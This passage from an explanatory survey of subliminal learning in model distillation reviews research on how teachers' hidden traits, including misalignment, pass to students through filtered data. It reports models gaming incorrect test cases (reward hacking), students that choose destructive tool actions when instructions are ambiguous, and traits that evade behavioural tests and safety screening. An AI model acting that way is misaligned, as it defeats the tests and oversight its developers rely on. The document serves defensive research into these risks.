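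The tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers when the researchers removed the default system prompt. Their activations were still shifted from the base model's toward those of the original teachers. Adding the students' average shift to the base model's activations made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, also without a system prompt. A behavioural test may therefore miss a trait because of the conditions it was run under.

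The persistence figures probably overstate the effect, since the researchers picked two of the three chains because their teachers' output passed the filter easily. Among eight teachers trained identically except for the random seed, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another chain, the teacher replied mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly everything and the owl preference disappeared.

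### What causes it

A prompt about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Researchers disagree about why learning those numbers also changes the student's favourite animal. Zur and colleagues (2025) propose that some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of one unavoidably raises another's. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to the few positions where teacher and student would predict different tokens, and found that it vanished when they left those tokens out of the loss.

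*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a rival account based on steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. It proposes that the teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns to reproduce it. One piece of evidence is that traits the vector could not induce directly did not pass to students either.

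Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α scales its size. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on number sequences at many ranks. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked in the middle (at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles) and weakened at high ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. Plausibly, a student with few directions available can match the teacher's digits only through changes that also carry the preference, while a student with more directions can match them without acquiring the preference.

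The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a wolf for students of a wolf-loving teacher, all at rank 32. The untrained model's share was 8.9%.

| Prompt during training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
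| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

When the two prompts don't match, the rates in the last two columns barely depend on how the student trained, which suggests they are the model's ordinary rates under those prompts.

Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive. Vo and colleagues note that the steering-vector study also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training, but that study took the restriction to be part of how the effect works. Many developers use LoRA, so an effect confined to it would still reach real students. OpenAI has not published the method behind its fine-tuning service, so the results with GPT models cannot settle whether the effect depends on low-rank training. The evidence suggests that developers who train all of a student's weights face less risk, at least from number sequences. Long reasoning traces could behave differently.

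Two other results suggest that the teacher's text is not the only way students acquire traits. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passed to students even in on-policy distillation, where they never train on the teacher's text. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher at all. They trained models on lists of random numbers and changed the animal that a model named as its favourite by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers whose omission had this effect varied between models and even between training runs, and they call the work preliminary.

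Long and Paulo's result matters for filters because it shows that selecting which data to keep can be enough to pass on a preference. In principle, a biased judge could pass on its bias through the traces it accepts. But they calculated how each number would move the model towards the chosen animal, and an ordinary judge does not select traces that precisely.

### Well-behaved outputs from a badly prompted teacher

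In the experiments above, the data show no sign of the trait. A filter that checks only the outcome can also miss a trait that is visible in the reasoning. In the LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tried to make a model worse using only good outcomes.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with a set of test cases that included one incorrect test. A solution could pass every test only by returning the wrong answer for that input, which the researchers counted as a hack. When a system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even by hacking, 28% of its solutions were hacks.

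The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and discarded the hacks, which left only 146 training examples. A model did the first check, and one of the researchers then checked many of the examples by hand, removing two or three hacks that the model had missed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking, then tested it on new problems of the same kind.

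The student hacked significantly more often than the original model. A second student, trained on the same solutions with the system prompt left in, hacked less often. Changing the prompt between writing the solutions and training on them was therefore enough to reverse the effect of the data.

The explanation probably lies in the reasoning. Half of the honest solutions mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one trace, the model was asked for the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the wrong value, considered a workaround, and decided that it would "initially implement the correct logic first". The code was correct, so the filter kept the trace. A student trained on many such traces with an ordinary prompt learns to think about the tests even when the prompt doesn't mention gaming them, and it sometimes games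 them. Answer-conditioned traces cause harm in a similar way, because the teacher's prompt also contains something that the student never sees.

Subliminal learning may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole cause. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both of which had hacked often before training. In every case, the student trained without the system prompt hacked more than the one trained with it.

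The training set was very small, and the researchers tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train a student on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They do not believe that this mechanism is why leading models game tests. The result is still a reason for caution about teachers with elaborate prompts, because filtering on outcomes removes the bad outcomes but leaves the reasoning habits that led to them.

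A contrast between prompts can also reduce the gaming of evaluation criteria. In the follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, this happened when the training prompt permitted more exploitation than the prompt used to write the data.

Filters that read the whole trace can also fail to stop unsafe behaviour from passing to the student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied models that carry out tasks with software tools. After training on filtered data from an unsafe teacher, the student's rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In a more realistic setting with working tools, it was 20 points higher than that of a control student trained on data in the same format. Neither keyword filtering nor a validated auditor prevented this, though results varied widely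 between training runs. The student mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but chose destructive actions more often when instructions were ambiguous. It scored 73.2% on GSM8K, compared with 70.4% for the baseline, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

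### Mixing teachers from different families

Using several teachers should weaken this kind of transfer because a teacher from another family does not share the student's base model, and because two teachers with different quirks push the student in different directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives direct evidence for the first reason, from Qwen students trained on numbers from OLMo, an open model from another developer, and OLMo students trained on numbers from Qwen. Across six tests with three animals, the rate at which students named the teacher's favourite animal rose by at most 1.3 points after training, and in four tests it fell.

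Using a teacher and student from different model families does not fully prevent traits from passing between them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that an animal preference passed from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student through ordinary chat answers and mathematics solutions. Vo and colleagues cite work suggesting that number sequences carry traits poorly between families because models represent numbers differently, whereas natural language carries them more easily. Reasoning traces are mostly natural language, so they may also carry traits between families.

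There is little direct evidence on how mixing data from several teachers affects the transfer of their traits. Prasanna and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found less transfer after mixing data from teachers with different biases. When Prasanna and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's data with the student model's own output, both the unwanted preference and the useful skill declined. Vo and colleagues list whether traits survive mixing as an open question. Nobody appears to have measured this for reasoning traces from several model families, the case that matters to a developer pooling teachers.

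Mixing also doesn't reduce traits the teachers share. For example, teachers that all trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces may have acquired some of the same habits, and pooling their outputs would reinforce those habits.

Filtering can also undo some of the mixing. Suppose three teachers contribute equal numbers of traces, and the filter keeps 90% of the first teacher's and 60% of each of the others'. The first teacher's share of the data rises from 33% to 43%, and the influence of its traits probably rises too. If only the first teacher shares the student's base model, it is the worst one to favour.

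A related defence acts after training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues for cases where several data sets exist for one task and a minority of them carry a trait. The method uses consensus among the trained models as they generate text, which keeps the trait out of their output, but a student trained on an affected data set still learns the trait.

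### Safeguards that do not read the data

If traces can look clean and still carry a teacher's traits, a developer has to examine the teachers and the student too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* concludes that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the data.

The teacher should be tested for unwanted behaviour before it writes any traces, with the system prompt it will use to write them. The 28% hack rate in the programming experiment came from GPT-4o-mini with a particular prompt, so testing the model without that prompt would not have measured it. Models that edit or paraphrase traces need the same tests. A teacher that has an unwanted trait can still pass by luck, or because the test omits the conditions that bring out the trait, as happened when the tenth-generation owl students were tested without their system prompt. It is unknown whether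 a model that has a trait but does not show it passes the trait on to its own students.

Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping track of where data came from. A useful record for each trace would include the model and version that wrote it, its full prompt, the sampling temperature, any model that edited it, and the filters it passed. It should also include what is known about the teacher's own training data, since a trait can survive several generations. These records can't detect a bad trait by themselves, but if a teacher later turns out to have one, the developer can use them to find and remove that teacher's traces instead of discarding all the data. If the student has a bad trait, the developer can look for the source by retraining the student several times, leaving out a different teacher's traces each time.

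The last check compares the student's behaviour before and after training. The agent study recommends testing in ambiguous situations, where its student's habits had changed most. The tests should use the training prompt, no prompt, and several other prompts. The sample also has to be large. If a student misbehaves once in a thousand answers, a developer needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

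Tests should also cover more than the trait seen in the teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how much students with the same base model shifted toward each possible answer. In 75.3% of 900 cases, students shifted more toward some other answer than toward the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A student could likewise pick up a related bad habit that a test for the teacher's exact habit would miss.

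All these tests require someone to guess what to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead reads acquired traits from the changes that LoRA training made to the student's weights, without the training data. The paper tests this method mainly on one model, with teachers that got their traits from a system prompt. If it works for teachers that acquired their traits in training, it could flag a trait that nobody had thought to test for.
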